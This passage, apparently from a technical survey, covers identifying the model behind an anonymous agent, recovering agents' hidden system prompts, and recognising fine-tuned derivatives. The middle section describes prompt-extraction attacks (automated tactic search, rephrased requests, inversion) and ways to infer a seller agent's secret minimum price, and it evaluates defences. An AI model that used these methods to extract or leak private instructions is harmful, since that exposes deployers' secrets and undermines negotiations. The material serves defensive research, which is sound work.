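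Access to probabilities differs between providers and models, and a provider can withdraw it. OpenRouter's catalogue lists the request options each model supports, so a customer can check for probabilities before planning a test that needs them.

### Who can see these traces

The model provider's customer is normally the deployer, and the counterparty receives only what the deployer's harness passes on.

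| Trace | API customer | Agent's counterparty | Carrier of the agent's traffic with its model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token counts, including hidden text | Yes, if the endpoint reports them | No | No |
| Token probabilities | Only if the API offers them | No | No |
| Gaps between tokens | Yes, if the reply streams | Only if the agent passes on the stream | Approximately, from the packets |
| Packet sizes and bursts | Yes | No | Yes |
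| Total response time | Yes | Yes, mixed with tool use and other delays | Yes |

The buyer in the earlier example can therefore use almost none of these methods on the seller's agent. It can use them on its own copy to check that a provider is serving the model it is paying to practise on. A marketplace that runs its sellers' agents and pays for their model calls is in a better position because, as the API customer, it receives the token counts.

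The buyer can still time whole messages. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, showed that a model's response time grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens it produces, even when the reply arrives all at once. In a simple form:

response time = fixed delay + number of tokens × time per token

Suppose a 100-token reply takes three seconds and a 400-token reply takes six. The extra 300 tokens took three seconds, which gives 10 milliseconds per token and a fixed delay of two seconds. A buyer could compare the time per token with that of providers serving the candidate models.

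Hidden reasoning can make the estimate unreliable because the number of reasoning tokens varies from reply to reply. In Parikh's tests, Grok 4.7 used between 29 and 498 of them per call. At 10 milliseconds each, they would add 0.3 to 5 seconds, a range wider than the three-second difference in the example. The buyer would need many replies of different lengths to average this out, and the result would still depend on the seller's choice of provider.

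## How system prompts, sampling, quantization and harnesses change a fingerprint

A reference profile records how a model behaved under particular conditions, but a real agent rarely runs under those conditions. Its deployer writes a system prompt, chooses a host and a harness, and may switch reasoning off. Any of these choices can change the agent's answers even though the model is the same.

The usual remedy is to collect more answers. This evens out bad luck, such as a model giving a rare answer twice in a row, but it doesn't always correct for a lasting change in how often the model gives each answer. With the likelihood score, the outcome depends on the average evidence per answer:

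average evidence = sum over answers a of q(a) × log [P(a, given the right model) ÷ P(a, given a rival)]

Here q(a) is how often the agent gives answer a under its deployer's settings, and the two probabilities come from the stored profiles. If the average is positive, the evidence for the right model tends to grow as the observer collects answers. If it is negative, more answers make the observer more certain of the wrong model.

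Suppose the right model's profile is 80% "red" and 20% "blue", and a rival's is 30% "red" and 70% "blue". The deployer's settings then change how often the agent says "red":

| Agent says "red" | Average evidence per answer | Typical odds after 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in its profile | 0.53 | 44,000 to 1 for the right model |
| 60% | 0.09 | 6 to 1 for the right model |
| 50% | −0.14 | 15 to 1 for the rival |

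At 60%, each answer is much weaker evidence than before, but enough answers still identify the right model, whereas at 50% they identify the wrong one. Asking new questions is safer than repeating old ones, because a setting that favours the rival on one question may not favour it on the next.

### System prompts

A model processes its system prompt before the question, so the prompt can affect the answer. Parikh tested two short system prompts on 14 models, using 31 of his one-word questions. He compared the answers with all 94 profiles, which he had collected without a system prompt.

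| System prompt | 10 questions, twice each | 20 questions, twice each | 31 questions, twice each | 31 questions, four times each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 60% | 82% | 89% | 94% |
| "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." | 56% | 74% | 86% | 91% |

The generic prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and the persona lowered it by 9 to 16. Using more answers recovered much of the loss, but under the Ava prompt it took 124 answers to reach about the accuracy that 40 gave without a prompt.

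A system prompt can degrade other methods far more. Parikh cites *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tried to detect clones from the similarity of their outputs. Adding one sentence about tone to the system prompt lowered the detection score on short structured outputs from 0.978 to 0.547. If 0.5 is chance on that scale, as it is on the most common one, the sentence removed nearly all of the signal. Parikh's one-word answers are even shorter but lost much less, so brevity alone doesn't explain the drop.

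Real services often have much longer instructions. *AdaptPrint* used 18 prompts for assistants ranging from a museum guide to a programming helper, and the longest prompt was about 21 times as long as the shortest. Its own method, which starts from the agent's replies, identified at least eight of the 12 target models under every prompt.

Older methods did better with more varied references. ZeroPrint, which relies on code-completion questions, identified 48.1% of the models when its references came from one general prompt and 78.2% when they came from all the other service prompts. Part of that gain probably came from having 12 candidate models instead of 27.

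Instructions also change what agents do. Lugoloobi and colleagues had four models shop on Amazon, first with a plain request and then with a six-step procedure that included starting with one concise search and inspecting the results in order. A classifier trained on plain sessions scored an F1 of 92% on other plain sessions but 44% on scripted ones. Training on scripted sessions raised the score on scripted sessions to 96%, and training on an equal mix gave 89% on plain sessions and 91% on scripted ones. A deployer could therefore use such a script to disguise a model, but only until the observer collects scripted sessions to train on.

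### Temperature

Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest words:

P(word) is proportional to exp(score of the word ÷ temperature)

Halving the temperature squares the odds between two words. If a model is 4 times as likely to output "red" as "blue" at temperature 1, it is 16 times as likely to at 0.5, and at 0 it always outputs "red". The ranking of words stays the same, so a profile collected at one temperature is still fairly useful at another.

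Yan and colleagues collected profiles at each model's default temperature, then varied the temperature on the five models that let users change it. Accuracy stayed close to its default level at temperatures from 0 to 0.7. At 1.0, it fell by 6.8 percentage points with one question and 2.7 with five.

Likelihood scoring tolerates randomness because it doesn't require one fixed answer. If a model gives an answer 20% of the time, that answer counts only mildly against it. A lower temperature often helps, since the agent gives its most common answer more often, but it can also mislead. Suppose the right model answers "red" 55% of the time in its profile and a rival does so 90% of the time. At temperature 0 the agent always answers "red", and each repeat favours the rival by 1.6 to 1, an error that only other questions can correct.

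To handle changes in temperature, Pasquini and colleagues trained LLMmap on answers from many sampling settings. *AdaptPrint* instead kept its references at temperature 0 and tested targets at six temperatures from 0 to 0.9. Identification did not get markedly worse, but with only 12 cases at each temperature, the test could easily have missed a small decline.

### Lower precision and different hosts

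Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision, which saves memory and usually makes the model cheaper to run. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts storage to about a quarter, but 4 bits can represent only 16 values, so the conversion rounds each weight to the nearest one. The rounding errors carry through the network and slightly change the score of every possible next token.

Such a change matters most when two answers are nearly tied, so a model's strong preferences are the most stable part of its fingerprint. Suppose rounding lowers the score of "red" by 0.2 relative to "blue". A model that output "red" 52.5% of the time now outputs it 47.5% of the time, and at temperature 0 it switches from always "red" to always "blue". If the model had output "red" 99.3% of the time, the same change would only reduce that to 99.2%.

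Serving software can change answers even when the weights are identical. A server processes requests in batches, and batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds the sums. Parikh cites *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 different completions in 1,000 attempts at temperature 0.

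Bruckner measured how much a model's answers differ between hosts. At temperature 0, models repeated the same answer for 90.4% of task-language combinations when one host served them, but for 84.5% when he pooled answers from different hosts. At temperature 1, he compared 34 pairs of hosts serving the same model and averaged the Jensen–Shannon distance over each pair's shared combinations.

| What he compared | Median distance |
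|---|---|
| Two halves of one model's answers | 0.140 |
| The same model at two hosts | 0.227 |
| Two different models | 0.463 |

Most hosts of the same model therefore resemble one another more than they resemble hosts of other models. But ten of the 34 same-model pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. Llama 3.2 3B had a distance of 0.716 between Cloudflare and Parasail, well above the median for different models. Quantization, hidden text, an updated version or a substituted model could each explain such a gap, and the distance alone can't show which one did.

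When Bruckner took the reference from a different host than the model being tested, the chance that a genuine match looked closer than a false one fell from 97% to 88%. A customer verifying a model should therefore collect the reference from the same host where possible.

Finding the best match among many models tolerates more variation than testing for equal answers, because the agent only has to resemble its own model more than any other. Parikh found that 22 of 96 endpoints answered differently from other hosts of the same advertised model, but 18 of those 22 still matched that model best. A test that requires equal answers would flag all 22, which is one way such tests wrongly flag honest hosts. Across all 96 endpoints, whose declared precision ranged from 16 bits to 4, 92 matched the advertised model best. Lower precision evidently doesn't often prevent identification. But neither Parikh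 nor Bruckner varied precision alone, so their results don't show how much lowering it reduces accuracy.

### Reasoning and the passage of time

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps that affect its answer, so switching reasoning off can make it answer like another model. Parikh found that one endpoint advertised as Kimi K2.5 answered without reasoning and matched Kimi K2, an earlier model that doesn't reason. When he switched reasoning off at the other hosts of Kimi K2.5, the three that returned usable answers also matched Kimi K2 most closely, with K2.5 second.

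Whether a model reasons also varies between hosts. Of 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned on almost every call, three never did, and one did on 38% of calls. Bruckner found that some hosts ignored his request to turn reasoning off, so observers can't always control the setting. Parikh suggests profiling each model with reasoning on and off, which should help, but he didn't test it. Even then, Kimi K2 and K2.5 may still be impossible to tell apart with these questions when reasoning is off.

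Time alone appears to matter less. When Parikh questioned 14 models again, weeks to three months after their first runs, their most common answers were the same as before on 89% of questions. When one day's answers were split in half, the two halves agreed on 84%, though each half had fewer samples, which made its most common answer less reliable. He found no sign of drift, but this check would miss changes in the less common answers. It also doesn't cover a provider replacing the model with a new version. Yan and colleagues treat each update as a new candidate and collect a new profile for it.

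### A new harness or task

Lugoloobi and colleagues compared two browser harnesses, using six models. Midscene.js gives the model only screenshots, while Browser Use gives it screenshots and the text of the page's code. The table shows the average F1 for each harness. Guessing would score about 17%.

| Website and training sessions | Tested on Midscene.js | Tested on Browser Use |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Midscene.js only | 81% | 10% |
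| Wikipedia, Browser Use only | 10% | 80% |
| Wikipedia, both | 75% | 78% |
| Amazon, Midscene.js only | 83% | 16% |
| Amazon, Browser Use only | 21% | 81% |
| Amazon, both | 81% | 74% |

The scores of 10% are worse than guessing, so the classifier was probably making consistent mistakes. This would happen if one model's habits on the new harness looked like another model's on the old one. Watching the agent for longer is unlikely to correct these mistakes. Training on both harnesses restored most of the accuracy, but the researchers didn't test the classifier on a third harness it hadn't been trained on.

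A new task can have the same effect on a single model. Qwen3.5-27B was the easiest model to identify on one set of Wikipedia questions, with an F1 of 97%, but its F1 fell to 2% when the classifier had trained on the other set. UI-TARS-1.5-7B still scored 71% after the same change. A model that is easy to identify on one task may therefore be hard to identify on another.

Answers to fixed questions held up much better. Yan and colleagues used one set of profiles for agents on four harnesses, each running seven models:

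| Harness | Accuracy after 10 answers | Accuracy after 30 answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 89.1% | 99.4% |
| Cline | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| Hermes | 97.2% | 100.0% |

Accuracy was lowest for Claude Sonnet 5 on OpenClaw, at 67.1% after ten answers. OpenClaw adds a notice that outside content is untrustworthy, which Yan and colleagues think may have changed the model's choices. Accuracy rose to 96.5% after thirty answers, so those choices must still have matched Claude Sonnet 5 better than the other models overall. The researchers drew all these trials from the same 50 answers per agent and model, so accuracy on new answers could be somewhat lower.

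Changing the task had little effect on overall accuracy but a large effect on the answers to some questions. Profiles collected during a neutral request identified the right model 99.8% of the time on that request, 99.1% during a weather query and 98.9% during a flight query. But when asked to choose a museum exhibit, MiniMax-M3 picked the dinosaur in 24 of 51 trials during the neutral request and something related to space in 9 of 10 during the flight query. An observer should therefore avoid questions close to the agent's work, such as asking a tool seller's agent to name a tool.

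### Recognising one particular deployment

Configuration changes that make a base model harder to identify can help an observer recognise a particular deployment of it. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) prompts a model for random sequences of zeros and ones and identifies it by the biases in its replies. As Parikh describes it, the method treats each configured copy of a model as a separate target, so changing the system prompt or precision creates a new target. Across 237 copies, it reached 96% accuracy when every copy was on file and 90% in an open-set test.

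Long sequences can reveal small differences. Suppose one copy repeats the previous digit 30% of the time and another repeats it 40% of the time. If each digit depends only on the one before, an observer who counts the repeats in 100 digits would confuse the two copies about 15% of the time. With four such sequences, the error falls to about 2%. (These rates are invented, and FLIPS may use other features of the sequences.)

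Identifying a model requires questions whose answers stay the same when the configuration changes. To recognise a particular deployment, a tester needs questions whose answers depend on the configuration too. A buyer who bargained with a seller's agent last month could repeat such questions to check whether the same configured agent is back. Even a routine edit to the system prompt might change the answers, though, and a mismatch wouldn't show whether the seller had changed the model, host or instructions.

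### When the model is not on the list

A matching program always has a best match, so it needs a rule for rejecting that match when the right model is missing from its candidates. Parikh's method has no such rule and assigns an unknown model to its nearest relative.

Yan and colleagues set a rejection threshold from the known models' own answers. They built each profile from 40 answers per question and used ten more to see how a genuine model compares with its own profile. They could then choose a threshold that rejects, for example, about 1% or 5% of genuine models. This is how often it caught unknown models with 30 questions:

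| Models on file | Unknown models | Caught at 1% false rejection | Caught at 5% false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 95.5% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 15 | 91.0% | 95.3% |
| 15 | 10 | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 20 | 5 | 79.7% | 89.9% |

A longer list makes it more likely that an unknown model resembles a model on it. The false-rejection rates apply only to the conditions in which the researchers set the threshold. A system prompt that changes the answers tends to make even the right model fit its profile less well, so a test on real agents would probably reject more known models than intended.

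*AdaptPrint* accepts the best match only if its similarity score leads the second-best by at least a set threshold. It uses this lead instead of a fixed minimum score because scores run higher for some agents than for others. Thresholds of 0.01 and 0.0125 gave the best balance. At 0.01, for example, a best score of 0.620 would be rejected if the second-best were 0.615. The rule may reject a correct match when a similar model is also on the candidate list. It may also accept a wrong match when the true model isn't on the list but a single relative of it is.

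Even if a model is easy to identify when it is on the list of candidates, it can be especially hard to recognize as unknown when it is left off. This happened with Seed-2.0-Lite in the browser tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues.

Suppose model A usually pauses for 4 seconds between actions, model B for 8 and model C for 14. If all three are candidates, C is easy to identify. If C is missing, the classifier learns only that long pauses indicate B. It is unsure about some of B's own sessions, where the pauses are around 6 seconds, but C's pauses are all long enough to be clearly classified as B. The classifier is therefore more confident when it mislabels C's sessions as B than when it labels B's sessions correctly.

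Measuring a session's distance from stored examples would help here, since 14 seconds is far from anything B does. LIDAR, the method for coding agents, uses such a distance, but it still failed to flag some unknown models.

### Changes, losses and remedies

The studies used different measures and numbers of candidates, so the sizes of the losses are not directly comparable.

| Change | Measured loss | What restores accuracy | Source |
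|---|---|---|---|
| Generic one-line system prompt | 6 to 9 points | More answers | Parikh |
| One-line persona | 9 to 16 points | About three times as many answers, for most of the loss | Parikh |
| Long service instructions | ZeroPrint identified 48% with references from one general prompt | References from many prompts: 78%, with fewer candidates | *AdaptPrint* |
| Scripted browsing procedure | F1 from 92% to 44% | Training on both kinds of session: 89% to 91% | Lugoloobi and colleagues |
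| Temperature of 1.0 | 6.8 points with one question, 2.7 with five | More questions | Yan and colleagues |
| Different host | Genuine match looks closer than a false one 88% of the time, down from 97% | A reference from the same host | Bruckner |
| Lower precision | Not measured separately | Probably references at the same precision | None |
| Reasoning switched off | Kimi K2.5 matches Kimi K2 | Profiles with reasoning on and off (untested) | Parikh |
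| Weeks to three months | None visible in the most common answers | A new profile after each model update | Parikh |
| New browser harness | F1 from about 80% to between 10% and 21% | Training on both harnesses: 74% to 81% | Lugoloobi and colleagues |
| New harness, fixed questions | 94.1% accuracy after 10 answers | 30 answers: 99.7% | Yan and colleagues |
| New browsing task, same website | F1 from between 73% and 79% to between 41% and 56% | Training on both tasks: 71% to 81% | Lugoloobi and colleagues |
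| New task, fixed questions | Less than 1 point | Questions unrelated to the task | Yan and colleagues |
| Model missing from the list | 20% of unknown models accepted, with 20 on file | A stricter threshold: 10% accepted, but more known models rejected | Yan and colleagues |

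## Recovering an agent's private instructions

A deployer may not mind if a buyer identifies its model, since many other agents run on the same one. The system prompt sets its agent apart, because it can contain the lowest acceptable price, the tactics and the persona. In an example from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), the owner of a used Honda Civic tells an agent to ask for $15,000, accept no less than $12,000, and end the conversation if the buyer offers less than $11,500. The agent must not reveal the minimum or that one exists. A buyer who rehearsed on the same model without these instructions would be practising against a seller with different limits.

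A reservation price is the lowest price a seller will accept or the highest a buyer will pay. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation test, gives its agents a reservation price and a rule never to reveal it. In another test, *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), once an agent discloses its reservation price, the simulated opponent offers exactly that price and won't change its offer. The agent can still make a deal, but it gains nothing from it.

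### Why the secrecy is weak

A model reads its system prompt and the other party's messages as one sequence of tokens. Some models use special markers to separate the two, but these don't stop a model from repeating what comes before them. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) recovered 87% of test prompts from GPT-3.5 and 86% from GPT-4, even though both models had such markers.

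An instruction to keep the prompt secret is more text in the same sequence, and it competes with the other party's request. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, studied this in three small open-weight models. They measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one:

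share for the defence = attention to the secrecy instruction ÷ (attention to the secrecy instruction + attention to the attacker's message)

The share of attention on the secrecy instruction tended to be lower when an attack succeeded, starting with the first token of the reply. The models' raw attention scores were only slightly higher for the attacker's message, but the exponential step that turns scores into attention widened the gap. This is a correlation in models much smaller than today's leading ones. Yang and colleagues trained a defence to strengthen attention to the secrecy instruction, and it reduced leaks, which is some evidence that attention matters.

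A model's answers reveal something about its system prompt even if the model never repeats it, because every answer depends on the prompt. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of system prompt explained an average of 24% of the variation in how similar answers were. It explained 43% for school maths problems, which a model can work through in many ways, but only 2% for general-knowledge questions.

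### Getting the model to repeat its instructions

The simplest way to recover a prompt is to ask for it in enough different ways that one works. Zhang and colleagues wrote five requests and had GPT-4 rephrase them into 100 more. Trying them all cost less than a dollar per prompt. They counted a prompt as recovered if their best guess contained at least 90% of its tokens in the right order. By that measure, they recovered 68% to 95% of prompts from each of 11 models.

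Commercial applications also leak their prompts. Yang and colleagues tested 200 applications on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze, and found leaks in 81% to 94% of them, depending on the platform. They asked developers to confirm the leaked text where possible. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if the same content appeared in at least seven of ten repetitions and two reviewers agreed. About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions to keep the prompt secret, so such instructions often fail. We can't tell how often they work without knowing what share of the applications that didn't leak also had them.

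Zheng and colleagues automated the search in *Just Ask*. Their agent has 14 tactics that take one message and 14 that take several. It chooses the next tactic by the highest value of:

score = success rate so far + √2 × √(ln(all attempts) ÷ attempts with this tactic)

The second term gives higher scores to tactics that the agent has rarely tried. Suppose that after ten attempts, one tactic has worked in three of five tries and another has failed in its only try. They score 1.56 and 2.15, so the agent tries the second tactic again.

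Zheng and colleagues report success on all 41 commercial models they tested in January 2026, but they measured success by consistency. The agent compared a model's answers across repeated attempts with the same tactic and across different tactics, and counted an average similarity of at least 0.7 as a success. Only 2% of the extractions were verbatim, 29% were detailed descriptions with specific rules, and 68% contained little more than a basic identity and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless.

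A model could produce such general guidelines from its training alone. Zheng and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, where billing records reveal hidden text for some models, but others may have had no system prompt to extract. The 100% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a buyer could recover a seller's instructions.

The tests with a known prompt are better evidence. They use an embedding model to score similarity in meaning, with a maximum score of 1.

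| Target | Source of the real prompt | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A subagent of Claude Code | Decompiled software | 0.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Published by xAI | 0.89 |
| Gemini CLI | Open source code | 0.87 |
| Codex CLI | Open source code | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast | Test prompts | 0.72 on average |

Two texts on the same subject can score well even if they disagree on an important detail, so a score of 0.72 doesn't mean that the agent recovered 72% of the prompt.

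For a secret such as a price, it is more useful to test whether an attacker gets the exact value. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), whose title states its result, is a capture-the-flag study, in which the attacker wins by obtaining a planted secret.

### Inferring instructions from ordinary answers

An observer can also try to infer an agent's instructions from its answers, a task called language model inversion. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) describes a second model, trained on 2.33 million prompts, that predicts a prompt from the probabilities for the next token. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by using the probabilities at many successive tokens, and also applied the method to hidden system prompts. Both methods need token probabilities, which an observer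 dealing with an anonymous agent almost never sees.

Other methods need only the text of the agent's answers. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) uses a trained model and 64 answers, while *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) uses five answers and no special training. Both can recover only instructions that affect the answers. If a seller's agent has an instruction for bulk orders but nobody asks about them, its answers may contain no trace of that instruction.

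An agent's reservation price affects its offers even if the agent never mentions it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) describes an agent that negotiates a health insurance premium for a customer with a budget of 3,000 dollars. The agent makes large concessions at first and smaller ones as it nears the budget, so the insurer can estimate the budget from the pattern. Encrypting the budget doesn't help, because the insurer only needs the offers to make this estimate.

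For example, suppose a seller's agent asks for 75 dollars, then 59, 51 and 47. Each concession is half the one before, so the ratio r is 0.5. If the pattern continues, the offers will approach:

limit = last offer − last concession × r ÷ (1 − r) = 47 − 4 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 43

The buyer has estimated the seller's cost without extracting any of the prompt. But a real agent may not concede in such a regular pattern, and its deployer can tell it to stop well above its true limit. The calculation gives the price at which the agent seems likely to stop, which may not be the lowest it would accept.

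### Testing a guessed prompt

Buyers can guess much of a seller's prompt, because most sellers want similar things. If they also know the base model, they can run it with the guess and compare its answers with the real agent's. Chen and colleagues developed such a test for companies that suspect a competitor of copying their prompt. For each question, it calculates:

gap = similarity(answers under the known prompt, suspect's answers) − similarity(answers under the known prompt, answers under an unrelated prompt)

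The unrelated prompt is a control, since two agents may answer a factual question similarly even if their instructions differ. The test uses 25 questions with three answers each and reports a match if the gap is positive for most questions.

Knowing the base model makes a large difference. Chen and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.88 when both agents ran on the same model and 0.73 when they ran on different models. AUC is the probability that a genuine match scores higher than a false one, and 0.5 is chance. In one same-model test, choosing questions on which the known and unrelated prompts gave the most different answers raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.98.

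The majority rule is too lenient, though. For genuine copies, the gap was positive on 79% of questions, so a majority of 25 would almost always detect them. But if an unrelated prompt is equally likely to produce a positive or negative gap, the rule would wrongly report a match half the time. Requiring 18 positive gaps out of 25 would reduce false matches to about 2% and still detect about 85% of copies. (Both figures assume that the questions are independent, which they aren't entirely.)

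### Recognising the prompt from a conversation

*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tests separately whether an agent's base model and system prompt can be recognized from ordinary conversations, including negotiations. A "detective" agent talked to agents built from six base models and 40 system prompts, on 70 topics. A classifier identified the base model from a few turns with 98% accuracy, and distinguished even GPT-OSS-20B from GPT-OSS-120B 95% of the time.

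System prompts were harder to recognise. Accuracy averaged 91% when the classifier had to choose between two prompts but didn't exceed 63% when it had to choose among many. Accuracy also depended on how much the prompts differed in meaning. The classifier distinguished a prompt from a short summary of it almost 99% of the time, but from a paraphrase less than 80% of the time. It also needed about 1,000 labelled conversations for each candidate combination of model and prompt, which is impractical when deployers can change their prompts at any time.

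White and colleagues therefore trained another program to judge whether two conversations came from the same agent, and tested it on prompts that it had never seen. All the non-matching pairs shared a base model, so the program couldn't rely on differences between models. Pooling conversations improved the results considerably:

| Conversations per agent | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
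| 50 | 0.94 |

The program recognised 37% of genuine matches when it had one conversation per agent and 76% when it had fifty, with a false-match rate of 7% to 10%. A buyer in a single negotiation would have a recognition rate close to the first figure, while a marketplace that sees many of an agent's conversations could approach the second.

The method also worked on five real airline assistants, with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.93 after the researchers removed airline names and randomised flight details. Having another model reword every reply lowered the AUC by 0.10 in a test with one target model, but pooling ten conversations brought it back to 0.94.

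The program doesn't reveal what an agent's instructions say, but a buyer could use it to compare the seller's agent with copies running on several guessed prompts. White and colleagues didn't test this. The paraphrase result suggests that this comparison might identify the right kind of prompt but not its exact wording.

### Checking a recovered prompt

A model can invent a convincing prompt, so observers need to check what they extract. They usually compare several extractions, because invented text tends to vary between attempts. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to estimate from such comparisons how much of the true prompt each extraction contained. Its high-confidence estimates were right more than 90% of the time for nearly all the models they examined. In the controlled tests by Zheng and colleagues, consistency between attempts also correlated closely with similarity to the real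 prompt.

Agreement between extractions is weaker evidence if the deployer has planted a decoy prompt, because the model may repeat the decoy every time. A published prompt can help, but it may be incomplete. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compared an official prompt with the matching leaked text and found the official version much shorter.

A buyer can best check a recovered prompt by running it on the suspected model and seeing whether the copy behaves like the seller's agent. The same test can help identify the model. Zhang and colleagues ran recovered prompts on six candidate models and chose the one whose answers most resembled the service's. They identified the right model for 72% of 60 test services, compared with 17% for guessing.

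A paraphrase is often good enough for this kind of copy. Chen and colleagues simulated good, partial and noisy extractions of a prompt, and their test recognised all of them about as well as careful handwritten paraphrases, or better. An agent told to "stay friendly but concede slowly" will probably bargain much like one told to "be warm and give ground gradually".

A wrong or missing number matters much more. If the real prompt sets a minimum of $43 and the recovered prompt sets $53, the two texts are almost identical, but a copy using the recovered prompt will reject a $46 offer that the real agent might accept. The buyer should check prices and deadlines separately, or rehearse with a range of values.

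### How well defences work

Telling a model to keep its prompt secret does little to prevent extraction. When Zheng and colleagues added a simple secrecy instruction to four leading models, the similarity between the extracted and real prompts fell by an average of 6%, though it rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. A long instruction that described the known extraction tactics and how to respond to them reduced the similarity by 18%.

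Developers can also train a model to refuse requests for its private instructions. None of these studies compared a model with and without that training, so its effect is uncertain. The closed commercial models in *Just Ask*, which probably had the most refusal training, revealed their instructions after an average of 4.8 turns, compared with 1.3 for community fine-tunes.

Yang and colleagues compared seven defences on three small open-weight models. A language model scored the replies from 1 to 10 on how much of the prompt they leaked and how useful they were to ordinary users.

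| Defence | Leak score (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra text in the prompt, including a decoy (four methods) | 5.3 to 7.1 | 6.0 to 7.6 |
| *PromptKeeper*, a statistical check of each reply | 2.5 to 5.9 | 4.0 to 5.6 |
| Learned vectors instead of a text prompt (two methods) | 1.1 to 2.0 | 4.0 to 5.3 |

The decoy scored 5.3 to 6.2 for leaks, so it protected the prompt little better than the other added text. *PromptKeeper* (2024) uses the probability of a reply to judge whether it contains information from the prompt, but in this comparison it also blocked many harmless replies. The learned vectors leaked least because they contain no readable text to repeat. Yang and colleagues' defence leaked about as little and was over 33% more useful on average. Both require access to the model's internals, which a deployer using a closed model doesn't have.

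A simpler filter blocks any reply that contains five consecutive words from the prompt. In one set of tests in *PSM* (2025), it cut the success rate of attacks from 20–42% to 1–9%. When the attacker asked for a paraphrase or translation, the rate fell only from 15–37% to 10–29%.

Filters work better when they protect a few exact values. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that searched replies for known secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. Such a filter suits passwords, which an agent never needs to write. A price is harder to protect this way, because a selling agent with a secret minimum of 43 dollars can reveal that it would accept 45 without writing "43".

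A secret is safest outside the prompt. A seller could keep its minimum price in a separate program that sends the agent only a decision to accept or reject each offer. The model then can't repeat the number, although the buyer may still estimate it from the agent's decisions. In *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, randomising offers reduced the accuracy of such estimates by 43% to 50%, and the agent still completed 90% of its negotiations.

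### What a recovered prompt leaves out

Even a perfect copy of the system prompt leaves out information the agent gets elsewhere. A seller's agent may look up stock levels, receive a rival's bid during the talks, or store a record of a buyer's past behavior. Once this information is in the model's context, it can leak in the same way as the prompt. Yang and colleagues found material from private documents in 4.7% of the leaked prompts and access credentials in 1.6%. But information that the agent hasn't yet retrieved can't leak from the model, and results from earlier conversations may be out of date.

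A buyer who builds a copy of the agent must therefore make up values for its stock, rival bids and memory. If the real agent has just received a report that its warehouse is full, it may accept a price that the copy rejected in every practice negotiation.

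## Recognising fine-tuned and derived models

A seller can fine-tune an open-weight model on its own sales records and keep the result private. A buyer then can't run the seller's model, only the public model it was derived from (its parent). The buyer's chance of identifying the parent depends on how closely the fine-tuned model still resembles it.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Fine-tuning adjusts the parent's weights to make the new training answers more likely. Developers normally keep the parent's tokenizer, because the weights include a learned list of numbers for each token and a new tokenizer would require relearning them. Matching token counts can therefore support a family link, within the limits described earlier. The fine-tuned model also keeps most of the parent's knowledge, along with its gaps. If the parent gave the wrong length for a minor river, a version fine-tuned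 on a few thousand sales conversations will probably give the same wrong length, because the new data doesn't include the correct one.

Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RAFP*, explain this with gradients. The gradient of an answer is the change in the weights that raises its probability fastest. When a model trains on a batch of examples, the log-probability of an answer outside the batch changes by roughly:

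change ≈ learning rate × average over the batch of (gradient of that answer · gradient of the training example)

The product in brackets is near zero when the two gradients have little to do with each other, so answers to questions unlike the training data should hardly change. Tsai and colleagues derive a limit on the change from one training step, which holds with probability 1 − δ if we ignore very small terms:

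change ≤ ηL² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) ÷ n)]

Here η is the learning rate, L is the largest possible gradient, n is the number of examples in the batch, and ρ is the share of training prompts as unusual as the question. With 128 examples, a ρ of 0.1% and a δ of 5%, the square bracket comes to 0.24, so the limit is about a quarter of the largest possible change. This guarantee is modest because it covers one step out of perhaps thousands and assumes that the effects of ordinary examples cancel out on average.

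Tsai and colleagues searched for fingerprints, which are strings of very unlikely tokens (a jumble of scripts and word fragments) that make the parent model give one particular odd reply. Their program starts with a random string, records the parent's reply, and then swaps tokens to make that reply more probable in both the parent and two fine-tuned versions of it. The search requires the parent's weights. After they fine-tuned four models on five datasets each, 93% to 100% of the fingerprints still worked, depending on the model.

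The share of fingerprints that worked varied more across nine public derivatives of Llama 2 7B, from 20% for the medical model Meditron to 100% for a Japanese model. No fingerprint worked on any of five unrelated models, but five are too few to show that false matches are rare. The strings are also easy to block. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found that a filter for improbable text could stop an earlier version of the method without making the model less useful.

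### Comparing the suspect with unrelated models

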